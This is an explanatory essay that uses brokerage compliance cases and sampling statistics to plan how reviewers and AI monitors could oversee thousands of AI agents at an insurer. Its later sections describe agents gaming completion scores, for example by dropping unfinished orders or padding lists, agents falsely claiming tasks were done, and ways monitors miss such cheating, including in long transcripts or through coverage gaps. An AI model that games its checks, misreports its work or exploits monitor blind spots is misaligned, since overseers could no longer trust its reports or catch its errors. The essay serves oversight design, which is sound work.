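Great Point Capital, a Chicago firm with about 200 brokers, failed at an earlier stage because its reviewers never raised the alarm. One of its brokers sent ordinary customers more than a thousand misleading emails about private placements, investments sold without a public offering. Dozens falsely described the broker as an investment banker. FINRA (2026) announced a settlement with the firm in its June list of disciplinary actions. FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Manipulative Trading and Misleading Emails* adds that the firm's software flagged 130 of the emails and staff marked them all as compliant.

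The software therefore caught at most 13% of the bad emails. That should have been enough, because one person sent them all, and a reviewer who recognised a single one as bad could have searched for the rest.

If reviewers had had even a 5% chance of recognising each of the 130 emails, independently of the others, the probability of missing them all would have been 0.95 to the power of 130, or about 0.1%. The misses therefore probably had a common cause, such as a reviewer who wasn't reading the emails or who misunderstood what brokers may tell customers. More alerts wouldn't have fixed either problem.

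The firm had procedures for escalating emails like these, but staff didn't follow them. It discovered the misleading emails only when a regulator's request prompted an internal investigation. For alerts about possible market manipulation, the written procedures didn't even explain what staff should look for or when to escalate, and no supervisor reviewed decisions to close alerts. Great Point paid $250,000 to settle both sets of charges, and a senior manager had to certify within 90 days that the firm had fixed the problems.

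### What an escalation duty needs

One person has to be responsible for each alert. At Salomon, four people knew about the false bid and each left the response to others. Sending an alert to a whole team risks the same mistake. The insurer could assign every alert to one reviewer, who would keep it until a particular colleague accepted it. This follows from the SEC's view that Meriwether remained responsible after passing the matter on. The reviewer also shouldn't have a stake in the agent's output. Akers's department depended on brokers who brought in revenue, yet he took over the special supervision of Glantz.

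Reviewers also need to know when to escalate. A single serious event should be enough, such as an agent paying an unapproved account or falsely claiming that a person had approved its work. Less serious alerts may matter only when they accumulate. Another settlement on FINRA's June list involved J.P. Morgan Securities, which failed to act reasonably on thousands of alerts about one broker's customers and has since paid those customers more than $55 million.

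A trigger based on the number of alerts has to allow for false alarms. With a 5% false alarm rate, an insurer's agent that finishes ten tasks a day will produce a false alert every two days on average. If false alarms are independent, about 58 of the 5,000 agents will produce three or more on a given day, but only about five will produce four or more. Six people could therefore handle escalations at four alerts, but escalations at three would take up much of their time. In practice false alarms will cluster, because an agent often repeats similar tasks, so the insurer would have to adjust the threshold. Software can count the alerts even if nobody has time to open them.

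The next requirement is a deadline, which Salomon's executives never set. Agents can do serious damage much faster than Mozer did, as an accident at the brokerage firm Knight Capital illustrates. Knight used software to send customers' orders to stock exchanges. In the summer of 2012, a technician forgot to copy new code to one of eight servers, which still held old, defective code. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails mentioning the error, starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted before the market opened at 9:30. Over the next 45 minutes, the server sent millions of unwanted orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

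A reviewer needs one deadline for deciding whether to stop a system and another for finding out what went wrong. The insurer might give a reviewer five minutes to decide whether to pause an agent that can make payments, then a day to investigate. Where five minutes is too long, the monitor should pause the agent automatically and leave a person to decide whether to restart it. Knight's main tool for monitoring risk couldn't stop orders and raised no automatic alerts about the firm's financial exposure. It relied on people to watch a screen and remember the limits.

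The owner of an alert must also have the power to restrict the agent while someone gathers the facts. Urban could only recommend firing Glantz, and Akers could refuse. At the insurer, a reviewer should be able to pause an agent without asking the team that uses it, and restarting it should require a second person's agreement. The investigation shouldn't rely on the agent's own account. The reviewer should check whether the agent has done the same thing before by searching its earlier transcripts and those of similar agents, because asking the agent is no better than accepting Mozer's denial.

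Finally, whoever closes an alert should record the reason. Great Point's staff could label an email "compliant" without explaining why. If they had been required to explain, someone might have checked whether the broker was registered as an investment banker. A useful record includes what the reviewer examined and why it was harmless, so that a colleague can check the reasoning later. If the insurer's reviewers spent one minute on this for each of their 216 daily readings, it would take 3.6 of the team's 36 reading hours. That is a substantial share of their time, but without a record it is hard to tell whether a reviewer considered an alert carefully before closing it.

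### Who can pause one agent, or all of them

Salomon needed to restrict one trader, but a company running agents may need to stop many at once, because a fault in shared instructions or in the underlying model can affect every agent that uses them. The insurer could give different people authority over different groups of agents.

| What to pause | Who can order it | Work delayed by a one-day pause |
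|---|---|---|
| One agent | Any reviewer | 10 tasks |
| The 500 agents that can make payments | The senior reviewer on duty | 5,000 tasks |
| Every agent running the same model | A named executive or deputy, always on call | Up to 50,000 tasks |

A more disruptive pause requires a more senior person to order it, but someone with that authority must always be reachable. If the executive is asleep and has no deputy, the reviewers are in much the same position as Urban. For the most dangerous faults, the insurer could let the senior reviewer pause everything for an hour while trying to reach the executive.

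The pattern of alerts can help reviewers decide how many agents to pause. If several agents with the same instructions make the same unusual payment, the instructions are the most likely cause, and pausing that group may be enough. If agents with unrelated instructions make the same payment, the fault may be in the model or in a tool they share. A reviewer who can't tell where the fault is should pause the larger group if the possible harm is serious and irreversible.

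A partial stop is sometimes enough. Salomon could have taken Mozer off customer bids, and the insurer could similarly block all payments while letting its agents continue with other work. This would disrupt less work than a full pause, so people would probably be more willing to order it on weak evidence.

Stopping agents can also do harm. For instance, if an agent is stopped after sending a payment but before recording it, another agent may send it again. Knight's staff made their problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, because the old code on those servers then began to misfire too. Knight had no procedures for such an incident, so staff had to improvise while the system was still trading. The insurer should practise each kind of pause, including the restart, on a small group of agents before an emergency.

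## Wilson-Davis and what a random sample can show

An escalation procedure is useful only if someone notices a problem. At Wilson-Davis, a small Salt Lake City brokerage that traded mostly low-priced securities, noticing problems was the job of one person, who was both president and chief compliance officer. From January to August 2013, the compliance chief alternated each week between reviewing 100 emails that the firm's email vendor had picked at random and reviewing the messages flagged by a list of 24 search terms.

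In October 2014 FINRA began investigating a former Wilson-Davis broker and obtained the broker's emails. *Your System is Not Enough* (2020), a blog post by the surveillance software vendor Behavox, says that the emails pointed to possible fraud and that FINRA wanted to know why Wilson-Davis's own reviews had missed it. Wilson-Davis settled in April 2019 without admitting or denying the findings and paid a $32,500 fine.

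The firm may have settled because fighting the case would have cost more than the fine. In a separate case about short sales, a FINRA panel fined the firm $1.47 million in 2018, and Wilson-Davis was still contesting it before the SEC eight years later (Wilson-Davis & Co., 2026).

### What FINRA objected to

In its June 2019 list of disciplinary actions, FINRA says the firm had no written procedures describing how it would review email. It also says that the random emails were not "a reasonable amount" of the firm's communications and that the search terms were too narrow to flag a meaningful sample.

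BrokeAndBroker's *Sonny Corleone At the Toll Booth* (2019), a blog post by the lawyer Bill Singer, gives more detail from the settlement letter. FINRA objected that the firm set the size of its random sample without considering which individuals, branch offices, departments or business units produced the emails. The lexicon wasn't based on the firm's risks. Two of its 24 terms produced the vast majority of alerts, at least one of those two raised far too many false alarms, and the firm didn't change the list in eight months.

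Singer accepted the criticism of the written procedures but not of the sample. FINRA didn't say how many emails would have been enough, how many bad ones the firm had missed, or what a better review would have prevented. Singer had also commented on FINRA's draft guidance in 2007, when several commenters warned that small firms might struggle to follow it.

The complaint about missing numbers is fair, but we can roughly estimate how much email the review covered. Eight months contain about 17 of the random weeks, so the compliance chief read about 1,700 random emails. The firm had about 36 brokers, which makes 47 emails per broker if they all wrote equally often. The firm's total email volume isn't public, but if each broker sent and received a total of 50 emails per working day, the firm handled 18,000 a fortnight, and the random sample of 100 would be about 0.6% of them. According to Behavox,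 many firms have settled on reviewing 1% to 2%, though it doesn't give a source or explain why that range should be enough.

### The chance of finding a bad item

Suppose a share *p* of a firm's emails are bad, and a reviewer reads *n* of them, picked at random. The chance that the first one is harmless is 1 − *p*. If the firm has far more emails than the reviewer reads, the chance is practically the same for every later pick, so the chance that all *n* are harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one is bad is whatever remains:

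1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 3% of the emails at Wilson-Davis had been bad, a sample of 100 would have had a 95% chance of containing at least one bad email. At a rate of 1%, the chance falls to 63%, and at 0.1% to about 10%. Across all 17 samples, though, the chance would have been 82% even at a rate of 0.1%. Random review on this scale is therefore quite good at finding misconduct that is common across a firm, if the reviewer recognises it and the firm can wait several months.

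### What a clean sample rules out

Usually nobody knows *p*, and the reviewer wants to learn something about it from the sample. Suppose all *n* emails are clean. A high bad rate would make that unlikely, so the result is evidence against high rates. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The limit is the value of *p* for which

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

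Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper limit on the bad rate, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

After 100 clean emails, the upper limit on the share of bad emails is 3%. Out of 18,000 emails a fortnight, as many as 540 could be bad, and a clean sample of 100 still wouldn't be very surprising.

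Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that they haven't seen yet. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller safety study that planned to include 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. When a study finds no cases of a side effect, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm.

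For transcripts, thoroughness means the reviewer's catch rate, which is the share of bad transcripts they recognise among those they read. If a reviewer catches three in four, 100 clean readings give only as much information as 75 by a perfect reviewer, so the upper limit on the bad rate rises from 3% to 4%. If they catch half, the limit is 6%. A company can estimate the catch rate with seeded tests, and it needs that estimate to put any limit on the bad rate.

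The rule doesn't include the total number of transcripts, so a company learns as much about its bad rate from 216 random readings out of 50,000 as from 216 out of five million. If the insurer's six reviewers find nothing wrong in a day's 216 readings, and never miss anything, the limit is 1.4%, or about 700 bad transcripts a day. After 20 clean working days it falls to 0.07%, or about 35 a day. To lower it to one in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 clean readings, which would take 139 working days. By then the insurer would probably have changed the agents' instructions or the model they run on, and the earliest readings would be of little use for judging its current agents.

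### One bad transcript and a bad habit

The percentage read matters much more when the aim is to catch a particular agent. If reviewers read 1% of transcripts at random, they have a 1% chance of reading any particular bad one. If an agent produces 20 bad transcripts, the reviewers' chance of reading at least one is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. With a 5% sample, it is 64%.

Reviewers must also recognise a bad transcript when they read it. Multiplying the share of transcripts they read by their catch rate before applying the formula accounts for the ones they miss. With a 1% sample and a 75% catch rate, each bad transcript has a 0.75% chance of being caught.

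| Bad transcripts from one agent | 1% sample, perfect reviewer | 1% sample, 75% catch rate | 5% sample, perfect reviewer | 5% sample, 75% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.75% | 5% | 3.75% |
| 20 | 18% | 14% | 64% | 53% |
| 100 | 63% | 53% | 99% | 98% |

Assuming 50 emails per broker per day, if a Wilson-Davis broker sent 20 bad emails during the eight months, the compliance chief had only about an 11% chance of reading at least one of them. Even at a firm that read 2% of its email, the chance would have been 33%.

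One broker at Great Point sent more than a thousand misleading emails. A 1% random sample would have contained about ten of them on average, and almost certainly at least one. But the staff there marked all 130 flagged emails as compliant. Their catch rate was close to zero, so they would have misjudged the randomly sampled emails too.

The insurer reads 0.43% of its transcripts. If one agent did something wrong once a day, reviewers with a 75% catch rate would take about 300 working days on average to find it. If 500 agents each did the same thing once a day because they shared a faulty instruction, the reviewers would have about an 80% chance of finding it on the first day. Random review is therefore much better at finding faults that many agents share than faults in a single agent.

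Random sampling is almost useless against a single disastrous act. If an agent sends a large payment to a fraudster, even a 5% sample will miss the transcript 95% of the time. The insurer has to require approval before large payments or have a monitor check every one.

### Reading more where the risk is higher

Most of the emails in a simple random sample come from the people who send the most. An office that produces 1% of a firm's email will be missing from 37% of samples of 100. Stratified sampling fixes this by dividing the records into groups and sampling each group separately. Wilson-Davis could have read two or three emails from each of its 36 brokers every fortnight. That would have partly met FINRA's objection without any extra reading, although a reviewer can learn very little about a broker from three emails.

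Groups shouldn't be too small. If the insurer divided its readings equally among 5,000 agents, each would get about 11 a year. Eleven clean readings rule out only bad rates above about 24%, so the insurer can't tell from them whether a particular agent is reliable. It would do better to group agents that have the same instructions and tools, because a fault in one is likely to affect the others.

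Reviewers can also use risk-weighted sampling, reading a larger share of the records from groups where problems are more likely or more harmful. FINRA, for example, suggests reading more email from brokers with a disciplinary history.

Suppose the insurer's past reviews suggest that 0.5% of the transcripts from its 500 payment agents are bad, compared with 0.1% of those from the other 4,500. The payment agents produce 5,000 transcripts a day, about 25 of them bad. The others produce 45,000, about 45 of them bad. This is what the team could expect from its 216 daily readings if it moved some of them to the payment agents:

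| Daily readings of payment agents | Daily readings of other agents | Bad transcripts read in 20 working days |
|---|---|---|
| 22 (same rate for all) | 194 | 6 |
| 108 | 108 | 13 |
| 162 | 54 | 17 |
| 216 | 0 | 22 |

An even split would more than double the number of bad transcripts that reviewers see, without adding staff. The benefit is probably even larger, since a bad payment tends to do more damage than a badly worded reply to a customer.

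### Why some readings must stay random

Going by the table alone, the insurer should use all its readings on the payment agents. But the 0.1% estimate for the other agents could be wrong, or become wrong after an update. If a new version of the claims software caused 2% of the other agents' transcripts to go bad, there would be 900 bad transcripts a day, and reviewers who read only payment transcripts would never see one. If they reserved 20 readings a day for the other agents, they would have a 78% chance of recognising the problem within a week, assuming a 75% catch rate.

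Randomly chosen transcripts are also the only ones the insurer can use to estimate how many of its transcripts are bad. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), chooses which of each firm's audits to inspect partly by risk, so the FRC (2025) warns readers of its annual review not to extrapolate the findings to all of a firm's audits. The insurer likewise can't extrapolate from transcripts that reviewers read because a monitor flagged them.

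Risk-weighted samples can still produce a fair estimate if reviewers choose transcripts at random within each group and the insurer then weights each group's results by its size. Suppose reviewers read 108 transcripts from each group and find two bad ones, both from payment agents. That group produces only 5,000 transcripts a day, so the best estimate is 93 bad transcripts a day across the company. Ignoring group size and applying the overall rate of two in 216, or 0.9%, would give 463. The 108 clean transcripts from the other group rule out only rates above 2.8%, or 1,250 bad transcripts a day, so most of the uncertainty is about the agents that the insurer considers safe.

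The simplest method is to reserve a small number of readings for transcripts drawn at random, with every transcript from every agent equally likely to be chosen. The insurer can compare the results with its risk ratings and correct the ratings if agents rated safe are worse than expected. Software should make the selection, because reviewers who pick for themselves may favour short transcripts or ones about work they understand.

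### How auditors set sample sizes

Financial auditors face a similar problem, and unlike FINRA, their standard-setters have published worked numerical examples. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for audits of US public companies. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, covers tests of controls, which are routine safeguards such as a manager's approval of each payment. To decide how many payments to check, the auditor considers the highest failure rate they could accept, the rate they expect, and how much risk they will take of trusting a control that fails more often than that maximum.

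In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who can accept a 5% failure rate checks 60 items and finds no failures. That result is good enough, and the rule of three gives the same answer, since 3/60 is 5%. If two or more items had failed, the auditor might have concluded that the risk was too high.

Large firms choose similar numbers. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six of them and calculated that their policies for testing controls implied samples of 22 to 59 items. The detection formula gives 22 for an auditor who accepts a 10% failure rate and wants 90% confidence, and 59 for one who accepts 5% and wants 95%. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* (2023) found a range of 10 to 60 items at seven large UK firms for controls that operate many times a day, although the firms rarely used either extreme. Two of these firms let auditors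 plan for one failure, which raised the sample from 25 items to 40.

By these standards, 100 emails a fortnight was a generous sample for estimating how often Wilson-Davis's staff broke the rules, but a poor way to find one dishonest broker among 36. FINRA's objection that the sample ignored individuals and offices makes most sense if the purpose was to find such a broker. FINRA never explained this, so other firms couldn't work out how many more emails to read.

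The insurer shouldn't copy the auditors' numbers. After reading 60 clean transcripts, it could still have 2,500 bad ones a day. Auditors can accept a 5% failure rate partly because a failed control often does no harm. As the PCAOB points out, a payment without a recorded approval may still be a proper payment. A bad transcript, however, usually records an actual mistake by the agent. To rule out rates above 0.1%, the insurer would need to read 3,000 transcripts and find no bad ones, which would take the whole team 14 days.

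Some of the auditors' other habits would transfer well. All seven firms in the FRC's review let auditors choose key items, such as very large transactions, test those individually and sample the rest. The insurer could likewise read the transcript of every payment above a certain size. The FRC also prefers random selection to "haphazard" selection, in which auditors pick items without any system while trying to avoid bias. It found that some audit teams had recorded haphazard samples as random.

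Auditors also consider whether the records they sample are complete. The PCAOB notes that sampling recorded debts cannot reveal unrecorded ones, so an auditor might start from later payments and check whether the debts they settled had been recorded. Similarly, if one of the insurer's agents made a payment that left no transcript, reading transcripts would not reveal it. Reviewers could find it by picking payments from the bank statement and looking for the matching transcripts.

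The PCAOB recognises that an auditor can examine every item and still miss an error. According to its wording in force until 15 December 2026, good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. That seems optimistic for transcript review, given that Great Point's staff misjudged 130 emails in a row.

Finally, auditors may take smaller samples when they have other evidence. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which covers audits of federal agencies, allows less detailed testing where the agency's own controls are effective. But the FRC reviewed real audits and found several teams that had overestimated their other evidence and so tested too few items, usually without recording their reasons. A company with a monitor could easily make the same mistake by cutting its random readings because the monitor seems to work. It should first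 measure the monitor's catch rate, which requires some of those random readings.

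## Raymond James and the choice of what to flag

Random review seldom finds a rare problem, so large brokerage firms mostly read the messages that software has flagged. Raymond James Financial Services had about 6,100 brokers in some 3,100 branches, according to AltsWire's *FINRA Fines Raymond James $2 Million for “Flawed” Email Surveillance*. Software flagged their emails using a lexicon, and a team of principals at head office read the alerts. In December 2017 FINRA fined the firm $2 million because millions of emails had escaped meaningful review over nine years. The firm settled without admitting or denying the charges.

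### What the lexicon missed

FINRA objected mainly that the lexicon couldn't find misconduct the firm should have expected, given its size, structure and disciplinary history. AltsWire reports that the lexicon couldn't identify emails suggesting that a broker was in financial trouble, borrowing from customers or lending to them, or recommending penny stocks, which the firm prohibited.

Raymond James never regularly tested whether the lexicon worked. It added and removed keywords over the years, but only to reduce false alarms, according to Behavox's *FINRA Fine for Raymond James a Timely Reminder* (2019). Reviewers notice false alarms because each one takes up their time, but nobody notices a missed email until a customer loses money, and perhaps not even then. A firm that counts only false alarms will keep removing keywords, and its reviewers will seem to become more efficient. Raymond James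 also had too few reviewers for a growing volume of email, which made removing keywords more tempting.

One broker fraudulently sold about $1 million of unregistered notes. At least 16 email threads contained evidence of the fraud, and the broker's branch manager could have detected it by reading them. Branch managers reviewed some emails by hand, but Behavox says brokers chose which of their own emails the managers saw.

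The firm also did not monitor the email of some employees who serviced customer accounts. It applied only part of the lexicon to the email of about 1,300 brokers, more than a fifth of the total, because their branches ran their own email servers.

FINRA penalised all these faults together, so the settlement doesn't show how much each one mattered. Cases at Merrill Lynch and TD Private Client Wealth are more informative because each mainly involved a single fault.

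### A lexicon borrowed from another business

Merrill Lynch invited customers who phoned its support centres to complete a survey with a space for written comments. Some of the comments were complaints, and brokerage firms must report statistics on written complaints to FINRA. In June 2026 the firm agreed to pay $225,000 for failing to report thousands of these complaints. According to FINRA, the firm had searched the comments with a lexicon originally meant for consumer banking products, although it used a different one to find brokerage complaints in its other messages.

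According to Nicholson's *Mismatched Compliance Lexicon Led to Thousands of Unreported Complaints at Merrill Lynch*, the firm received more than 220,000 written responses in 2023. It reported 2,423 complaints on time that year and failed to report more than 1,600 others. The lexicon had missed more than 85% of the unreported ones. Most were about poor service, but some customers couldn't access their money, as FindKnowDo's *FINRA Censures Firm for Unreported Call-Center Complaints* notes.

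These figures separate the lexicon's mistakes from the staff's. The lexicon failed to flag about 1,360 of the unreported complaints. It flagged at most about 240 of them, and those are the only ones that staff could have recovered by reading the alerts more carefully. Even if the lexicon flagged every complaint that Merrill reported, it caught only about two-thirds of the roughly 4,000 complaints. On the same assumption, staff recognised about 90% of the flagged complaints.

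Staff also often overlooked complaints in unflagged responses, because Merrill's guidance was clearer about how to identify complaints in flagged ones.

A small random sample would probably have exposed the problem. At least 0.6% of the unflagged responses in 2023 were reportable complaints, so someone who read 500 of them at random would have had about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The failure lasted from 2018 to 2023. Merrill found it, reported it to FINRA, and reviewed a year of past responses.

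### Emails that never reached the queue

In November 2023 FINRA fined TD Private Client Wealth $600,000 for failing to review about 3.5 million emails from 691 employee accounts, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Fines TD Private Client Wealth for Email Review Failures* (2023). Between 2013 and 2022, the firm often forgot to add new employees' accounts to the electronic review queue, so those emails went unreviewed regardless of how good its lexicon was.

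About 860 people joined the firm in that time. Global Relay's *FINRA censures and fines TD Private Client Wealth* says roughly 43% of them had not been added to the queue within five days. At least 34 were missing for over a year, and at least two for over five years. The written procedures didn't explain how to add an account, who should do it or when, and departments misunderstood which of them was responsible. The only check was an occasional manual comparison of the queue with a list of new employees.

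Compliance staff noticed missing accounts in November 2018 and August 2019 and asked the IT department to add them. Nobody checked that it had done so, and some accounts remained missing until February 2022. FINRA's *February 2017 Disciplinary Actions* (2017) records a similar gap at Allstate Financial Services, which left about 3,500 secondary email accounts off its monitoring list.

An account outside the queue raises no alerts, so in the firm's statistics it looks like the account of an honest broker. This makes it easy for a company to overestimate its monitor. If the insurer's monitor catches 90% of the bad transcripts it scores, but a fifth of all transcripts never reach it, it catches about 72% of all bad transcripts.

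### Why most alerts are false

Even a monitor that sees everything can raise mostly false alarms when bad transcripts are rare. Suppose five of the insurer's 50,000 daily transcripts are seriously bad, and its monitor has a 90% catch rate and a 1% false alarm rate. On an average day, the monitor flags 4.5 of the bad transcripts and about 500 of the 49,995 harmless ones. Precision is 4.5 out of 504.5, or about 0.9%, so reviewers would have to open about 112 alerts for each real problem.

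The general formula uses the base rate *p*, which is the share of all transcripts that are bad, along with the catch rate *c* and the false alarm rate *f*:

precision = *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is tiny, precision depends mostly on false alarms. A perfect catch rate would raise the insurer's precision only from 0.9% to 1%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor would have to flag only about one in 11,000 harmless transcripts.

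A monitor with 0.9% precision is still very useful. If the six reviewers read 216 random transcripts a day, they would find one of these bad transcripts about every 46 working days. If they read 216 randomly chosen alerts instead, they would find about two a day. But each reviewer would go roughly three days between real problems and have to stay attentive through more than a hundred false alarms in that time.

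The base rate also depends on what the company counts as bad. If it includes every severe misstatement of success, and these occur in 2% of transcripts, the same monitor would produce 900 true alerts and 490 false ones, a precision of 65%. A precision figure for one company or one kind of problem is therefore little help in predicting the figure for another.

### Where to set the threshold

Many AI monitors raise an alert when a transcript's score is above a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more bad transcripts. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical. The last column assumes that the six reviewers read every alert on days with up to 216, and a random 216 on days with more.

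| Threshold | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Alerts a day | Precision | Bad transcripts read a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% | 2,505 | 0.2% | 0.4 |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 504 | 0.9% | 1.9 |
| High | 80% | 0.4% | 204 | 2% | 4.0 |
| Very high | 50% | 0.05% | 27 | 9% | 2.5 |

The high threshold works best here because it nearly fills the reviewers' day and leaves 12 readings for random review. At the lower thresholds, reviewers waste most of their time on false alarms. At the very high threshold, the alerts look much more accurate and reviewers have time to spare, but half the bad transcripts never reach them. A manager who judged the monitor by its precision would choose the very high threshold and repeat Raymond James's mistake.

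A low threshold does less harm if reviewers start with the highest scores, because the top 216 transcripts are the same wherever the threshold is. But the rest of the alerts then go unread, and some firms have been penalized for that too. The insurer could also set a lower threshold for agents that can make payments.

A threshold can also be part of the definition of an alert. FINRA reported two such cases in August 2026. The brokerage TradingBlock had software to detect spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders without intending to carry them out. The software raised an alert only if the trader cancelled the fake order within seconds of completing a genuine one. Orders for rarely traded options can sit unfilled for minutes, so the firm missed a customer who was spoofing more slowly. Outset Global Trading's software for detecting customers who dominated the market in a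 security excluded anyone who accounted for less than half of the average daily volume.

Thresholds don't transfer well between AI monitors either. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes monitors that score responses from 0 to 10. Because the monitors used different parts of the scale, the researchers set a separate threshold for each monitor in each setting, aiming for a 5% false alarm rate. A company that replaces its monitor with a newer model can't assume a score of 7 still means the same thing.

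A false alarm rate that is low per action can be much higher per transcript. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a detector with a nominal 5% false alarm rate per action raised at least one flag in 59% of episodes. If the insurer's agents take 20 actions per task, a detector with a 1% rate per action could flag 18% of harmless transcripts, or about 9,000 a day. The real number would probably be lower, because false alarms tend to cluster in the same transcripts.

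### Keyword lists and AI monitors

A lexicon is cheap and predictable. Anyone can run it on old messages, see which phrase raised each alert, and count how many of that phrase's alerts were real. But it finds only the words on the list, so it misses a customer who describes a loan without using the word "loan" and flags a harmless email about a student loan. An AI monitor can read the whole transcript and use the context. Its weaknesses are harder to predict, so the company has to test it on a large set of transcripts that people have labelled good or bad, and repeat the test whenever the monitor's model or instructions change. The set should include many kinds of misconduct and some very long transcripts.

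Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, compared AI monitors with fixed rules, which work like a lexicon for actions. An agent had to match orders to delivery records, and it could see a score for the share of orders on its list that were complete. It could cheat by dropping unfinished orders from the list, or by marking orders complete without citing the delivery records. Two rules, one for each trick, caught all 14 cases of cheating and flagged one of 35 honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model, caught nine of the 14, also with one false alarm. The comparison favours the rules, because Kezendirane used the same definitions to decide which cases were cheating.

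Neither method handled a new trick well. In 25 further transcripts, the agent raised its score by adding irrelevant orders to its list and completing them. The rules and Gemini flagged none of these transcripts, although Gemini's explanations usually described the extra orders correctly, and one version of its instructions defined manipulation as any action that raised the score without real progress. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged all 25, but every explanation gave the same false reason, that the agent had removed required orders. A reviewer who checked that claim against the record would have found it false and might have closed the alert.

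Changing a monitor's instructions can have much the same effect as changing its threshold. With one set of instructions, the Llama monitor caught four of the 14 original attempts and raised no false alarms on the 35 honest failures. With another set, it caught 13 of the attempts but also flagged 20 of the honest failures.

Word-based software can still do well on some problems. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer service agents that told customers a job was done when it wasn't. Advani used examples to train a simple detector to recognize words that tended to accompany false claims. Given one false claim and one true one, the detector scored the false one as more suspicious about 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best of five AI judges did so 64% of the time. The judges gave too much weight to confident closing messages. They were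 older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones may do better.

Advani also reports that when each method flagged 10% of transcripts, the detector caught 72% of the false claims and the best judge only 13%. This comparison is misleading. The published precision figures imply that false claims made up about 7% of the detector's test set but about 45% of the judge's. If 45% of transcripts contain false claims, a judge that flags 10% of transcripts can catch at most 22% of the false claims, even if every flag is correct.

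Like Merrill's lexicon, the detector did worse on a business it wasn't trained on. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell from 83% to about 69%. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business raised it to between 79% and 83%. Combining the detector with an AI judge helped slightly, because each caught some false claims that the other missed.

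### What AI monitors overlook

A transcript doesn't contain all the evidence a monitor needs. In *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge had to decide from only the task, the transcript and the result whether an agent had gamed its test. It missed 65% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. The researchers conclude that the transcript alone doesn't contain enough information. Missing information would explain results no better than guessing, but the judge did worse than that, so something in the transcripts probably misled it too. The test used only a few dozen transcripts, but a monitor for the insurer's payment agents should still be able to see the bank's records as well as the agents' account of what they paid.

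AI monitors can also rely too heavily on what they read. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) examined their mistakes on coding transcripts. Some monitors passed a transcript because the user seemed satisfied or the agent was open about what it was doing. They also tended to treat fake implementations as poor engineering.

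Monitors also miss more in long transcripts. Kezendirane cites a 2026 study by Martin and Roger in which leading monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens (roughly 600,000 words) of harmless activity. A catch rate measured on short transcripts may therefore greatly overstate what a monitor will catch when an agent has worked all day.

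### How accurate current monitors are

The best recent figures come from *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), which tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as monitors on three sets of long agent tasks. The monitors had to decide whether an agent had done something that its user needed to know about. With the raw records, they caught between 46% and 90% of these cases, with false alarm rates from 22% to 88%. Both the 90% and the 88% came from GPT-5.6 Luna on the same set of tasks, where it flagged nearly everything. The paper's own method, which bases the monitor's judgement on evidence from the record, usually helped. On one set, it cut GLM-5.3's false alarm rate from 24% to 12% and raised its catch rate from 72% to 76%.

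At 12%, the insurer would still get about 6,000 false alerts a day. But each set contained equal numbers of cases that did and didn't need reporting, and the harmless ones were presumably harder to judge than most everyday transcripts.

A monitor in real use can raise far fewer alerts. OpenAI ran one on tens of millions of its internal coding transcripts over five months, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 transcripts raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest level. The moderate alerts came from fewer than one in 10,000 transcripts, a rate that would produce under five a day at the insurer's volume.

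This shows that false alarms can be rare, but not that the monitor catches most of the bad transcripts. OpenAI's evidence for the latter is that the monitor flagged every incident employees had reported, along with others they hadn't. Employees mostly report problems they can see, so this is weak evidence that the monitor catches subtle ones.

### Testing a flagging system

The insurer should test coverage first. Each day it should compare the number of transcripts its agents produced with the number the monitor scored. The two counts should come from separate systems, because an agent missing from the insurer's own list could be missing from both. The AI provider's bill could supply one count, since it includes every agent that used the model. The insurer should also check that the monitor received whole transcripts. Better still, the harness could block an agent from starting until the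 monitor confirms that it is receiving the transcript. Kezendirane notes that METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found in October 2026 that coverage could fail even in OpenAI's monitoring.

Reading unflagged transcripts at random can reveal a common blind spot, such as the one at Merrill, but it is much too slow for finding rare ones. If the insurer's monitor misses one bad transcript every two days, a team that reads 20 unflagged transcripts a day would take about 20 years on average to find one. Reading transcripts that scored just below the threshold should find bad transcripts faster, although it will miss those that the monitor scored as completely harmless.

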